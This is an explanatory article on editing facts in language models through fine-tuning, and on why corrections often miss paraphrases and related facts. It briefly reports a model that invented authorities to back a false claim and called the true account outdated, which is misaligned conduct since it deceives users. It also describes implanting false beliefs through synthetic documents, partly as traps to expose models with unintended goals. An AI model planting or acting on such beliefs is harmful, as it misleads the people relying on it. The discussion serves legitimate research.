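# Correcting a fact in a language model by further training, and why the correction may not carry over to other wordings

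## How a language model holds a fact and how training changes it

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents that ends at some date. The documents contain errors, and some facts change after that date, so any model gives some answers that its developers or users will want to correct. One remedy is to fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on text that states the right answer.

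A language model whose training text ends in 2023 may answer that the newest member of NATO is Finland, which joined in April 2023. That answer is out of date because Sweden joined in March 2024. A short run of fine-tuning on the sentence "The newest member of NATO is Sweden" will often change how the model completes that sentence, but the model may still answer "Finland" when a user asks which country joined the alliance last.

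### From a prompt to an answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models that appear in much of the research on this subject, have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Each token becomes a list of numbers, its hidden state, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and nothing else in the model moves information between positions. The feed-forward part (many papers write "MLP") works on each hidden state separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there:

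new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The largest version of GPT-2 does this 48 times. The model then uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt to compute a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If "Finland" has a logit of 14 and "Sweden" has one of 12, Finland is about 7.4 times as probable as Sweden.

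Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern all these computations. That version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. The training program runs the model on a piece of text, looks up the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is near zero when the model put almost all its probability on the right token, and it grows as that probability shrinks. A gradient step then changes the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss on the current text. Fine-tuning repeats these steps, starting from the already trained model. On the NATO sentence, each step raises the logit of "Sweden" and lowers that of "Finland".

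A language model computes its answer afresh from each prompt, and none of its weights is labeled "newest member of NATO". A database would store the fact in one cell, and overwriting that cell would change the answer to every query that reads it. The prompts "The newest member of NATO is" and "Which country joined NATO most recently?" mean the same thing to a person, but they are different strings of tokens. They produce different hidden states in the model, so the two computations may not rely on the same weights.

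In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured how far different wordings of a fact rely on the same neurons (single units of a feed-forward layer). They took several wordings of each fact in a standard collection and searched for the neurons that contributed most to the answer. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, all three of their search methods found largely different neurons for different wordings of 77% of the facts. On average, only about 3% of the neurons found for such a fact appeared under more than one wording. They then changed the weights of the neurons found for one wording. Where wordings shared neurons, the new answer appeared about equally often for the original wording and for the others (scores of 0.30 and 0.29). Where they did not, the score was 0.29 for the original wording and 0.08 for the others.

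Some of the missing overlap may be noise, since *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) notes that such search methods often have low precision. Scores near 0.3 indicate that the rewriting was also crude. But noise alone would not explain why the edit carried over for one group of facts and not the other.

### The standard picture of recall, and the dispute over it

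A widely used account of how a model gets from prompt to answer comes mainly from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every hidden state. They then ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", which tended to make the model less likely to answer "Seattle". Finally, they repeated the noisy run with a single hidden state restored from the first run, to measure how much of the answer's probability returned. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, restoring the feed-forward contribution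 recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, found that as the subject passes through the layers, its hidden state comes to encode words related to it. When they switched off a run of early feed-forward layers at the subject's position, the share of related words they could read from the hidden state fell by about 88%. Attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute needed to answer the question, and they could see this extraction directly in 68% of the GPT-2 prompts.

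In the example, the feed-forward layers add associations such as Brussels, alliance and Finland to the hidden state at "NATO". Later attention layers use the words "newest member" to select Finland and copy it to the end of the prompt. The two studies are compatible except on whether the first step happens mainly in early or middle layers.

This picture is disputed on several grounds. If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, it should also show where to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For 652 facts in GPT-J, they compared the tracing result at each layer with the success of an edit at that layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result explained a further 0.1%. According to *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), follow-up work has confirmed this on other models.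 An edit can therefore succeed in a layer where tracing finds little, and a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same techniques to grammar. They traced the difference between "this" and "these" to two neurons, just as others had traced facts to a handful of neurons. They argue that the feed-forward weights hold patterns of word use, and that speaking of stored knowledge is "at best, an oversimplification".

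The account may also not hold for every family of models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, reproduced it for GPT and Llama models, but found that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the early attention layers contributed more than the feed-forward layers. Their first two tests gave conflicting results for Qwen, which they resolved with a third, harsher test that blocked the layers' output altogether.

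Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose a more radical alternative in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They trained a one-layer model on random facts about 4,096 subjects and found that the facts were stored in the list of numbers representing each subject. The feed-forward layer only selected the attribute the question asked about. When they froze that layer and wrote new facts into the subjects' representations, it answered many questions about those facts without retraining. Their evidence for full-sized models is only correlational. The attributes can be read from the subject's hidden state, but we would expect that under the standard picture too.

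*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still counts the editing and probing studies as strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts. The safest reading is that these layers matter a great deal in many models, that a single fact is spread over many layers, and that nobody can identify the specific weights responsible for "Finland".

### What counts as a successful edit

An edit is a deliberate change to what a model says about one fact, made by changing its weights. Researchers usually write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The NATO edit replaces (NATO, newest member, Finland) with (NATO, newest member, Sweden). Most studies score the result on three measures, usually citing the survey *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) for them.

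Reliability is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the trained wording, such as completing "The newest member of NATO is" with "Sweden". Paraphrase generalisation is the share for which it gives the new answer to wordings absent from the training text, such as "Which country joined NATO most recently?" Locality is the degree to which answers that should not change stay the same. After the edit, the model should still name Helsinki as the capital of Finland and Croatia as the newest member of the European Union, though an imprecise edit can easily change the second answer to Sweden.

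*InstructEdit* (2024) uses a common definition of locality, which compares the model's answers after an edit with its earlier answers rather than with the correct ones. A wrong answer therefore counts as a success if the edit leaves it unchanged.

Papers use different names for these measures. Meng and colleagues write "efficacy" for reliability and "specificity" for locality. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) also uses "specificity" for leaving other facts alone, but uses "locality" to mean confining an edit to a small part of the weights. Papers also score edits differently. Some count an edit as successful only if the new answer becomes the most probable one, while Hase and colleagues measure how much of the possible gain in probability the edit achieved. If the probability of "Sweden" rises from 5% to 43%, the edit scores 0.4, though the model may still print "Finland".

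### Ways to supply the new fact

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Many studies restrict training to one layer or one matrix, which limits side effects but can also limit how far the correction generalizes.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, for example, it can train two thin matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Their product has the same shape as the original matrix and is added to it. Training then adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The model's answer changes much as it would under ordinary fine-tuning, and the developer can later remove the addition.

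Locate-then-edit methods compute a change to selected layers that, on the standard picture, hold the fact. The first well-known one is ROME, from Meng and colleagues. It treats a matrix W in one feed-forward layer as a store that returns a value *v* for a key *k*. For the key, ROME averages the layer's internal activity at the last token of "NATO" over a set of short texts that end in that name. For the value, it searches for an output that would make the model complete the prompt with "Sweden" while its general description of NATO stays about the same. Then it solves for a change Δ such that

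(W + Δ)*k* = *v*

and the keys of other facts still return nearly their old values. Gradient descent serves only to find *v*; the change to the weights comes from a formula. Two successors fill out the family, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe it. MEMIT handles thousands of facts together by trading off the new keys against the old ones, and AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave a sample of existing keys untouched.

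A user can also put the fact in the prompt: "Sweden joined NATO in March 2024. Which country is its newest member?" Search tools that fetch documents for a model do this automatically. This is not an edit in the sense above, because it changes no weights, and so it cannot damage anything else the model has learned. It often takes less work than further training, but the model will answer "Finland" again when the prompt lacks that sentence.

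### How the problem first appeared

*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) was an early paper to measure the mismatch between a model's answers to the trained wording and its answers to paraphrases. The researchers used two models that are small by present standards, BERT to judge claims true or false and BART to answer short questions. They picked a new target answer for one input and fine-tuned the model until it gave that answer or had taken 100 gradient steps. They then tested it on machine-made paraphrases and unrelated inputs.

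| Task and weights trained | New answer, trained wording | New answer, paraphrases | Other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, first layer only | 100% | 42% | 99% |
| Fact-checking, all layers | 100% | 96% | 87% |
| Question answering, first layer only | 99% | 90% | 91% |
| Question answering, all layers | 100% | 98% | 68% |

The first row became the classic example of the problem. The model scored perfectly on the trained input but failed on more than half of its paraphrases. The third row shows that this doesn't always happen, since the same method reached 90% on paraphrases when the task was answering questions. In both tasks, training all the layers carried the correction over to more paraphrases but also changed more of the model's other answers.

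De Cao and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning overfits to specific inputs, so they replaced it with a second network that learns to predict a suitable weight change for each fact. On fact-checking, its corrections carried over to 83% of paraphrases, or 95% when it was also trained on paraphrases, while about 98% of other answers stayed the same. Other specialised editors followed, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and for several years their developers treated plain fine-tuning mainly as a weak baseline. That view is now outdated, because Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, traced much of fine-tuning's poor performance to how editing studies had run the training.

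## Deciding what the correction should change

The sentence "The newest member of NATO is Sweden" supplies one new answer, and the editor (the person making the edit) still has to decide which other answers should change with it. Better training settings don't settle this question, so it helps to write the decision down before training. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit as a requested change plus a list of related facts that should change too, each with its old and new answer, and a list of facts that should stay as they are. The editor can then use the lists as the test, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether an unexpected answer counts as a failure.

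### Three kinds of edit

Editing studies cover three kinds of change and often test them as if they were one. An update replaces an answer that used to be correct, as in the NATO example. An error correction replaces an answer that was never correct, such as a wrong date for NATO's founding. An implanted falsehood replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, usually for research. These changes differ in how much of the model's earlier training text contradicts the new answer.

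When the correction is an update, the model may have very little earlier belief that conflicts with it. Text written in 2023 cannot contradict the claim that Sweden joined NATO in March 2024. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) treat facts dated after the training text ends as ones with no earlier belief to overcome. The NATO example is slightly harder, because the training text already answers the undated question of which member is newest. Models also tend to decline questions about recent events. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) asked open-ended questions about such events. Unedited models declined about half the time, and fine-tuned models about a fifth of the time. Anyone correcting the NATO fact has to decide whether "My information ends in 2023" counts as a wrong answer.

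The amount of training text that contradicts a correction depends on why the model made the error. A model may get a date wrong because few documents gave the date, in which case little text contradicts the correction, or because a great many documents repeated the same mistake.

Researchers implant falsehoods for several purposes. Wang and colleagues wanted, for example, to overwrite dangerous knowledge with harmless errors, and to set traps that would expose a model with goals its developers did not intend. Here the researcher chooses how much text to contradict. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, sorted 24 false claims into four grades:

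- Events after the training text ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. No training text contradicts these.
- Earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. Some text contradicts these, but basic knowledge of the world does not.
- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
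- Egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

An editor can estimate a model's resistance to a correction before training. Slocum and colleagues gave the unedited model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. On most of their measures, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well training later implanted the false claim. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted much less.

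Most tests of editing methods use falsehoods, even when the stated purpose is to fix mistakes. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) explains that unedited models often already favour the correct answer, so a test built on true facts would leave little to change. But Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, object that tests using falsehoods reveal little about fixing errors, and they cite earlier work in which planting falsehoods proved easier than correcting mistakes. They add that better tests are scarce because, as models improve, their remaining errors concentrate on hard questions, for which people struggle to write reliable answers. Tests can instead use events later than the training text, though these may not represent old, misunderstood facts. *ScEdit* (2025) separates planting falsehoods from updating facts, with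 1,830 counterfactual cases and 1,762 real updates drawn from Wikipedia.

The standard of success also depends on the kind of change. The grading instructions in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) require the judging model to treat the reference answers as authoritative even when they conflict with well-known facts. That rule is right for a deliberate falsehood, but an update or an error correction should be judged against the actual facts, because the editor's list can be wrong.

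### A specification for the NATO edit

The table below sets out the NATO edit for a model whose knowledge was accurate at the end of 2023.

| Type of question | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | The newest member of NATO is | Finland | Sweden |
| Paraphrase | Which country joined NATO most recently? | Finland | Sweden |
| Alias | Which country is the newest member of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization? | Finland | Sweden |
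| Reversed question | Which military alliance has Sweden as its newest member? | None | NATO |
| Consequence | How many members does NATO have? | 31 | 32 |
| Consequence | What is the capital of NATO's newest member? | Helsinki | Stockholm |
| Consequence | Which Nordic countries are outside NATO? | Sweden | None |
| Past fact | When did Finland join NATO? | April 2023 | April 2023 |
| Past fact | Which member was the newest at the end of 2023? | Finland | Finland |
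| Related fact | Is Finland a member of NATO? | Yes | Yes |
| Unrelated fact | Which country is the newest member of the European Union? | Croatia | Croatia |

Many of these rows depend on whether the question refers to a country by its role or by its name. The answer to a question about "NATO's newest member" should change when another country takes over that role, but the answer to a question that names Finland should usually stay the same. *Towards a Principled Evaluation* gives a similar example, in which the answer to "Who is the spouse of the British prime minister?" changed after Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak, although neither man had a new spouse.

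A correction should leave facts about the past unchanged, but these are easy to overlook. The usual notation for an edit replaces one object with another. When Sweden joined NATO, it replaced Finland as the newest member, but all 31 existing members stayed on the membership list. *COMPKE* (2025) tests edits to lists of this kind, in which some entries are removed, some stay and others are added. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that models sometimes applied new knowledge where it did not belong, and argues that a model must keep track of time to handle conflicting updates. After the NATO edit, for example, the model should still answer "Finland" when asked which country was the newest member at the end of 2023.

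An editor needs to know both which answers should change and which should stay the same, because a model can do well on one group and badly on the other. In *what happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a 3-billion-parameter model's related beliefs changed in the expected direction, but its unrelated beliefs changed too. An 8-billion-parameter model did better on the unrelated beliefs and worse on the related ones.

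### Why logic does not settle the list

It would be convenient to derive the whole table from the new fact by logic. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on this problem, called belief revision, for decades. The best-known theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It describes how a perfectly rational agent would add a new belief to an existing set. The agent must accept the new belief, avoid contradictions where possible and otherwise change as little as it can. As Camargo (2026) explains in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, the agent must also reach the same result whatever the wording of the new belief. For a language model, this last rule would require a correction to carry over to every paraphrase.

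These rules do not determine the number of members, however. Suppose a model gives the number of NATO members as 31, not counting Sweden, and is then trained on the fact that Sweden is the newest member. Its answers would be consistent if the number rose to 32, but also if the number stayed at 31 and some other country was listed as having left. People choose 32 because they know that countries do not normally leave NATO, which the correction does not state.

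According to *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), the theory also assumes that the agent always defers to new information, and it does not constrain how one revision should depend on earlier ones. An editor who updates the same model every year would want guidance on both points.

Hase and colleagues argue that model editing has inherited these difficulties and added some of its own. They list 12 problems in three groups.

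The first group concerns what an edited model should say. New information often fits several possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian or both something else. The right conclusion also depends on background beliefs, which differ between models. A model that answers "31" after the NATO edit may have revised badly, or it may have reasoned well from a false belief that a member had left. Extreme edits are even harder to judge. If the moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the model should conclude that the Apollo astronauts brought cheese home and called it rock. A typical edit also comes without a source or surrounding conversation, so the model has no grounds for judging whether to trust it. Finally, checking every consequence takes computation, so a sensible agent stops checking at some point.

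The second group of problems affects anyone who writes a test. Many consequences of a fact are only probable. Learning that a newly discovered animal has a backbone should change the estimated probability that it is venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. Some facts are also too vague to have one right answer. In a widely used test set, the expected answer for Tom Hanks's profession is "actor", though a Google search returned 13 professions. This group also includes the shortage of tests for real errors.

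The third group concerns whether language models have beliefs that an editor can revise. A model trained on the work of many authors may imitate different authors in different contexts, and an edit might reach only some of them. The model might also act more like a database, which is not designed to keep its entries consistent. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and Hase and colleagues see little reason why a few more gradient steps of that kind should produce a rational revision. They do mention evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources, which suggests some ability to weigh evidence. The desired degree of confidence is also ambiguous, because a model can express 80% confidence either by giving "Sweden" a probability of 80% or by giving the sentence "Sweden, I am 80% sure" a probability near 100%. An edit to the probability of "Sweden" may leave the written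 statement unchanged.

### A controlled test against a rational standard

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate exactly how a model should respond to an edit. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from 100,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database. Some facts made others more likely. For instance, a person's place of education affected the probabilities of different occupations. They then trained a small language model of 83 million parameters from scratch on this corpus until it had memorized more than 90% of the facts.

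For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by counting evidence, to the same corpus. For a basic fact such as a person's university, its formula is

P(university) = (1 + sentences naming that university) / (possible universities + all sentences about where the person studied)

For a dependent fact, it averages over the possibilities:

P(occupation) = sum over universities of P(occupation given university) × P(university)

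The researchers treated each edit as equivalent to 1,000 new sentences, or to the smallest number that raised the new fact's probability to 95%. If 60% of the people educated at the new university are politicians, the probability that this person is a politician should therefore move close to 60%.

The edits were made with LoRA and tested on 5,000 cases. The language model always gave the new answer to the trained sentence, and its answers about other people and things hardly changed. But where the edit should also have changed a dependent fact about the same subject, accuracy fell from 97% to 1%. In one case the language model learned a writer's new university but still gave her occupation as Hollywood producer, whereas the Bayesian model changed it to politician.

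The model also failed simple checks of logic. Learning a sentence did not lead it to accept the same sentence followed by "is true". It had also done poorly on such checks before the edits, so editing alone cannot explain the failure. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, and they tried only one editing method. To set an exact standard, they had to decide by hand which kinds of fact depended on which. An editor of an ordinary language model has no such list for the real world.

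Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, had already gone further, arguing against relying on edits to fix a model's errors. They prefer, among other approaches, systems that keep facts in separate documents. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) takes a similar view and favours supplying new facts in the prompt. Hase and colleagues reply that models in use need to learn new facts over time and that developers should be able to control individual beliefs. Moving the facts into documents would not settle what a correction should change either, because a model given a document about Sweden's accession still has to work out whether NATO has 31 members or 32.

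### Describing the world in which the fact holds

Slocum and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with their false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the pull between them to a quarter under Newton's law, but would cut it to an eighth under an inverse cube law. It is unclear whether the length of the year would then change or something else would compensate.

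The answer depends on the overall strength of gravity under the new law, which the claim doesn't specify. If the editor sets it so that the Sun pulls on Earth as hard as it does now, a circular orbit at Earth's present distance would still take a year, but the slightest disturbance would send the planet spiralling inward or outward. If the editor instead keeps the weight of objects on Earth's surface unchanged, the Sun's pull on Earth would become about 23,500 times weaker, because Earth's distance from the Sun is about 23,500 times Earth's radius. A circular orbit at that distance would take about 150 years, and Earth, at its present speed, would fly off into space.

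A practical way to decide what the correction should change is to write a "universe context", a several-paragraph account of a world where the fact is true. Wang and colleagues start from such an account and extract key facts that summarize the new belief. Sutradhar and Roger have a language model write five to eight paragraphs that treat the claim as uncontroversial, along with six to ten key facts. In the gravity example, the account could state whether the length of the year stays the same and why.

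For the NATO edit, the account might state that Hungary's parliament approved Sweden's membership in February 2024, that Sweden became the 32nd member on March 7, and that Finland and the other 30 members remained. This establishes the number of members and protects the facts about Finland. The editor can then use the account to generate training documents. When a bug in Wang and colleagues' software kept the account from reaching the model that wrote the documents, some of them were inconsistent.

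Researchers can also use the account to grade the model's answers. They usually write a second account, of a world in which the old answer is true. In Sutradhar and Roger's tests, a judging model receives both accounts, without labels showing which is true, and classifies each answer by the account it fits.

The editor still chooses what to include, and no account covers every question. One of Sutradhar and Roger's false facts places New York City in the Himalayas and makes it the capital of Canada. A test question asks for the elevation of Canada's capital in metres, which the claim alone does not determine. A model may fill such gaps itself. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model to accept facts from its prompt, and it invented authorities to support a false claim and called the true account outdated. The editor can look up missing details for a real update, but someone has to invent them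 for a false one.

The choice of the second account also affects the score. Another LessWrong post, *learning new facts can change llm behaviour*, implanted a speculative scenario about the future. No true version existed, so the post used an invented rival scenario, closer to prevailing opinion, and measured which of the two the model's answers fitted better. Even a true alternative can make a poor comparison. Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy recent events that tended to be surprising, so the unedited model often treated the false versions as more plausible. A high score on one of those facts may have little to do with the training.

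## What repeated training on the corrected sentence does

The simplest way to make the NATO edit is to run gradient steps on one sentence, "The newest member of NATO is Sweden", until the model gives the new answer. The arithmetic of those steps explains why the answer to this prompt changes so quickly and gives a first idea of how much of the change carries over to other wordings.

### The push from a single step

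If the training program computes the loss only on the last word, the cross-entropy loss is −log P(Sweden). This is about 3.0 when "Sweden" has a probability of 5% and about 0.05 when the probability is 95%.

Before changing any weights, the program works out how the loss responds to each logit. The answer is a standard result, which Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives. For every token in the vocabulary,

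gradient = predicted probability − target

The target is 1 for "Sweden" and 0 for every other token. If the model gives Sweden 5%, Finland 80% and all other tokens together 15%, the gradient is −0.95 for Sweden, +0.80 for Finland and a total of +0.15 for the rest. A gradient step moves against the gradient, so it raises Sweden's logit and lowers all the others, Finland's the most.

This push weakens as the answer becomes more likely. When the probability of Sweden reaches 95%, its gradient is −0.05, about a nineteenth of the starting size. At 99.9%, it is about a thousandth of the starting size. Repeating the sentence therefore changes the model very little once training has mostly succeeded.

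The early steps can be very effective. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice science questions and saw the loss drop abruptly each time a new pass through the same questions began. It fell from about 0.8 to 0.5 after the first pass and to below 0.2 after the second. In another run, they varied the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. The model later did best on questions it was first trained on while the learning rate was high, as one would expect if it had memorised them after a single exposure. They inferred this memorisation from loss curves and did not test reworded questions.

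Many training programs compute the loss on every word of the sentence, not just the last, so the same arithmetic applies at each position. Few sentences that begin with "The" continue with "newest", so the error at that position starts large and may still be large after the model has learned "Sweden". If it is, further repetition mostly teaches the model to produce this particular sentence.

### How a step on one prompt changes another

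All prompts share the same weights, so a step on one prompt can change the answers to others. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse this effect with a first-order formula, which treats the effect of a small change in the weights as proportional to the change. For a trained prompt and a test prompt, it reads

change in log probabilities on the test prompt ≈ −η × A × K × G

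Here η is the learning rate, and the log probabilities cover every possible next token.

G is the model's error on the trained prompt, the list of predicted probabilities minus targets given above. Training adjusts the weights in response to this error, which shrinks as the model learns the sentence.

K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similar the two prompts are for this particular model. For each prompt, one can calculate how much a logit would move if each weight changed slightly, which gives a list with one number per weight. Multiplying the lists for two prompts entry by entry and adding the products gives a large number if the same weight changes move both logits in the same direction, and zero if the logits depend on entirely separate weights. K contains these numbers for all pairs of logits. This similarity can be low for prompts with the same meaning and high for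 prompts with different meanings.

A converts changes in logits into changes in log probabilities by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities for the test prompt. Suppose only Sweden and Finland are possible answers, and a step raises Sweden's logit by 0.5 and lowers Finland's by 0.5. If Sweden has a probability of 5% on the test prompt, the weighted average is −0.45, so Sweden's log probability rises by 0.95. If Sweden has a probability of 95%, the same step raises its log probability by only 0.05.

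Ren illustrates the formula with a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also made it more likely to answer "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but had almost no effect on its answers for an image of a 0.

The formula holds for small steps, because the part it leaves out grows with the square of the learning rate. Over a long training run, K changes as the weights change, but Ren's analysis requires only that the ranking of prompts by similarity stay fairly stable. In the digit experiment, this was roughly true after the first 30 of 1,000 passes through the data.

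A stricter version of the theory treats K as constant, which makes all of fine-tuning a linear problem. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) studied when this is reasonable in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They added a penalty for moving away from the original weights and proved an upper limit on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. Their limit on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off with it. The proofs assume squared error rather than cross-entropy, and too strong a penalty made fine-tuning less effective. They also cite earlier experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning was not close to linear. So for a long training run on a single sentence, the formula is a better guide to the direction of change than to the final probabilities.

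### A worked example with two answers

A toy model makes the consequences concrete. Only two answers are possible, and the margin is Sweden's logit minus Finland's:

P(Sweden) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

A fixed unit vector represents the hidden state at the end of each prompt. Training changes only the output weights that turn this vector into a margin. Every prompt starts at a margin of −3, which gives Sweden a probability of 4.7%.

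Each step on the trained wording adds a multiple of its vector to the output weights. The margin of any other prompt therefore rises by the same amount times the cosine between the two vectors, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones:

new margin = −3 + cosine × (rise in the margin of the trained wording)

The cosine serves as K. If training raises the log-odds of "Sweden" for the trained wording from −3 to +3, the increase is 6. A paraphrase that also starts at −3 and has a cosine of 0.6 then reaches −3 + 3.6 = +0.6, which is a 64.6% probability of "Sweden". A paraphrase with a cosine of 0.3 reaches −1.2, or 23.1%, so the model still answers "Finland". The table gives the probability of "Sweden" at three points in training.

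| Prompt | Cosine | Trained wording at margin 0 | Trained wording at +3 | Trained wording at +7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained wording | 1 | 50% | 95.3% | 99.9% |
| Close paraphrase | 0.6 | 23.1% | 64.6% | 95.3% |
| Distant paraphrase | 0.3 | 10.9% | 23.1% | 50% |
| Prompt with no similarity | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The model's answer to the distant paraphrase changes only when the margin on the trained wording passes +7, where the gradient is about a thousandth of its starting size. If the first step raises the margin by about 0.1, the trained wording reaches even odds after roughly 40 steps and +3 after 260, but it needs about 11,000 steps to reach +7. An editor who stops as soon as the model answers the trained wording correctly will stop long before the answer to the paraphrase changes.

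Longer training can also make answers to other questions wrong, because the update's effect on a prompt doesn't depend on what the prompt means. If the prompt "The country whose capital is Helsinki is" also has a cosine of 0.6 with the trained wording, its probability of "Sweden" rises to 64.6%, just as it does for the close paraphrase.

The toy model uses invented cosines and fixed vectors, whereas real fine-tuning usually changes earlier layers too and can bring the hidden states of two paraphrases closer together or push them apart. Real prompts also start from different margins. If a distant paraphrase started at −1 instead of −3, its margin would be +0.8 when the trained wording reached +3, and the model would answer "Sweden" to both. The step counts assume plain gradient steps. Adam, the most common training algorithm, rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, so it would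 take far fewer steps to cover the last stretch. A real vocabulary also has thousands of other tokens that take some of the probability.

### Which prompts a real model treats as similar

Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, measured this similarity directly. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on each of a set of sentences about invented things, and recorded how each copy's loss changed on all the other sentences. The influence of one sentence on another depended strongly on shared words and only weakly on meaning. Training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" made the model no more likely to produce "A is bigger than C" than "C is bigger than A". The model did much better when the facts were in its prompt.

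If the NATO edit behaves the same way, a training step on "The newest member of NATO is Sweden" could change the model's completion of "The newest member of the European Union is" more than its answer to "Which country joined the alliance last?"

Matelsky and colleagues also point out that, to first order, training on one sentence changes the loss on another by the same amount as training on the other would change the loss on the first. This symmetry is a limit in the theory, because logical consequence often works in only one direction. Sweden being NATO's newest member implies that it is a member, but being a member does not imply that it is the newest. In Phi-3 the influences were generally unequal, so plain first-order steps do not fully describe those runs, but the inequalities did not follow the logic of the sentences. The study covers one small model and a single exposure to each sentence,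 so it is weak evidence about longer training or larger models.

Ren studied how training on one answer affects other answers to the same prompt. The experiments used 5,000 examples from each of two collections of chat prompts, with models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The probability of the trained answer rose throughout training. The probability of rephrased versions rose at first and then fell, while that of scrambled, ungrammatical versions fell from early on. Ren's explanation is that training on one answer at first also raises the probability of similar answers. This effect weakens as the error shrinks, and because all the probabilities must add up to 1, further increases for the trained answer then lower the probability of its paraphrases. Repeating the NATO sentence enough times might therefore make the model less likely to give a correct answer in other words, such as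 "Sweden's accession in 2024 made it the newest member".

### How far each exposure raises a fact, and how the gain decays

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learns new facts during training. They used OLMo, an open model with published copies from different stages of its original training. They resumed that training and added 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to the ordinary text. Each passage had 15 test sentences. Five repeated a sentence from the passage, five paraphrased those sentences, and five required the model to combine several statements. After every training step, the researchers recorded the log probability of the final phrase of each test sentence.

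In one version of the experiment, the model saw the same passage ten times, once every 100 steps. In another it saw a different paraphrase each time, and in a third it saw the passage only once. Log probability rose immediately after each exposure, then partly fell back. The rise was largest for the original wording, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for combined statements. The first exposure had a larger effect than later ones. When the model saw varied paraphrases, the gap between the original wording and the paraphrased tests almost disappeared.

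Repeating the identical passage produced larger gains on all three kinds of test, including paraphrases. But these gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods were at a similar level. Someone who tests paraphrases straight after training could therefore overestimate the benefit of repetition.

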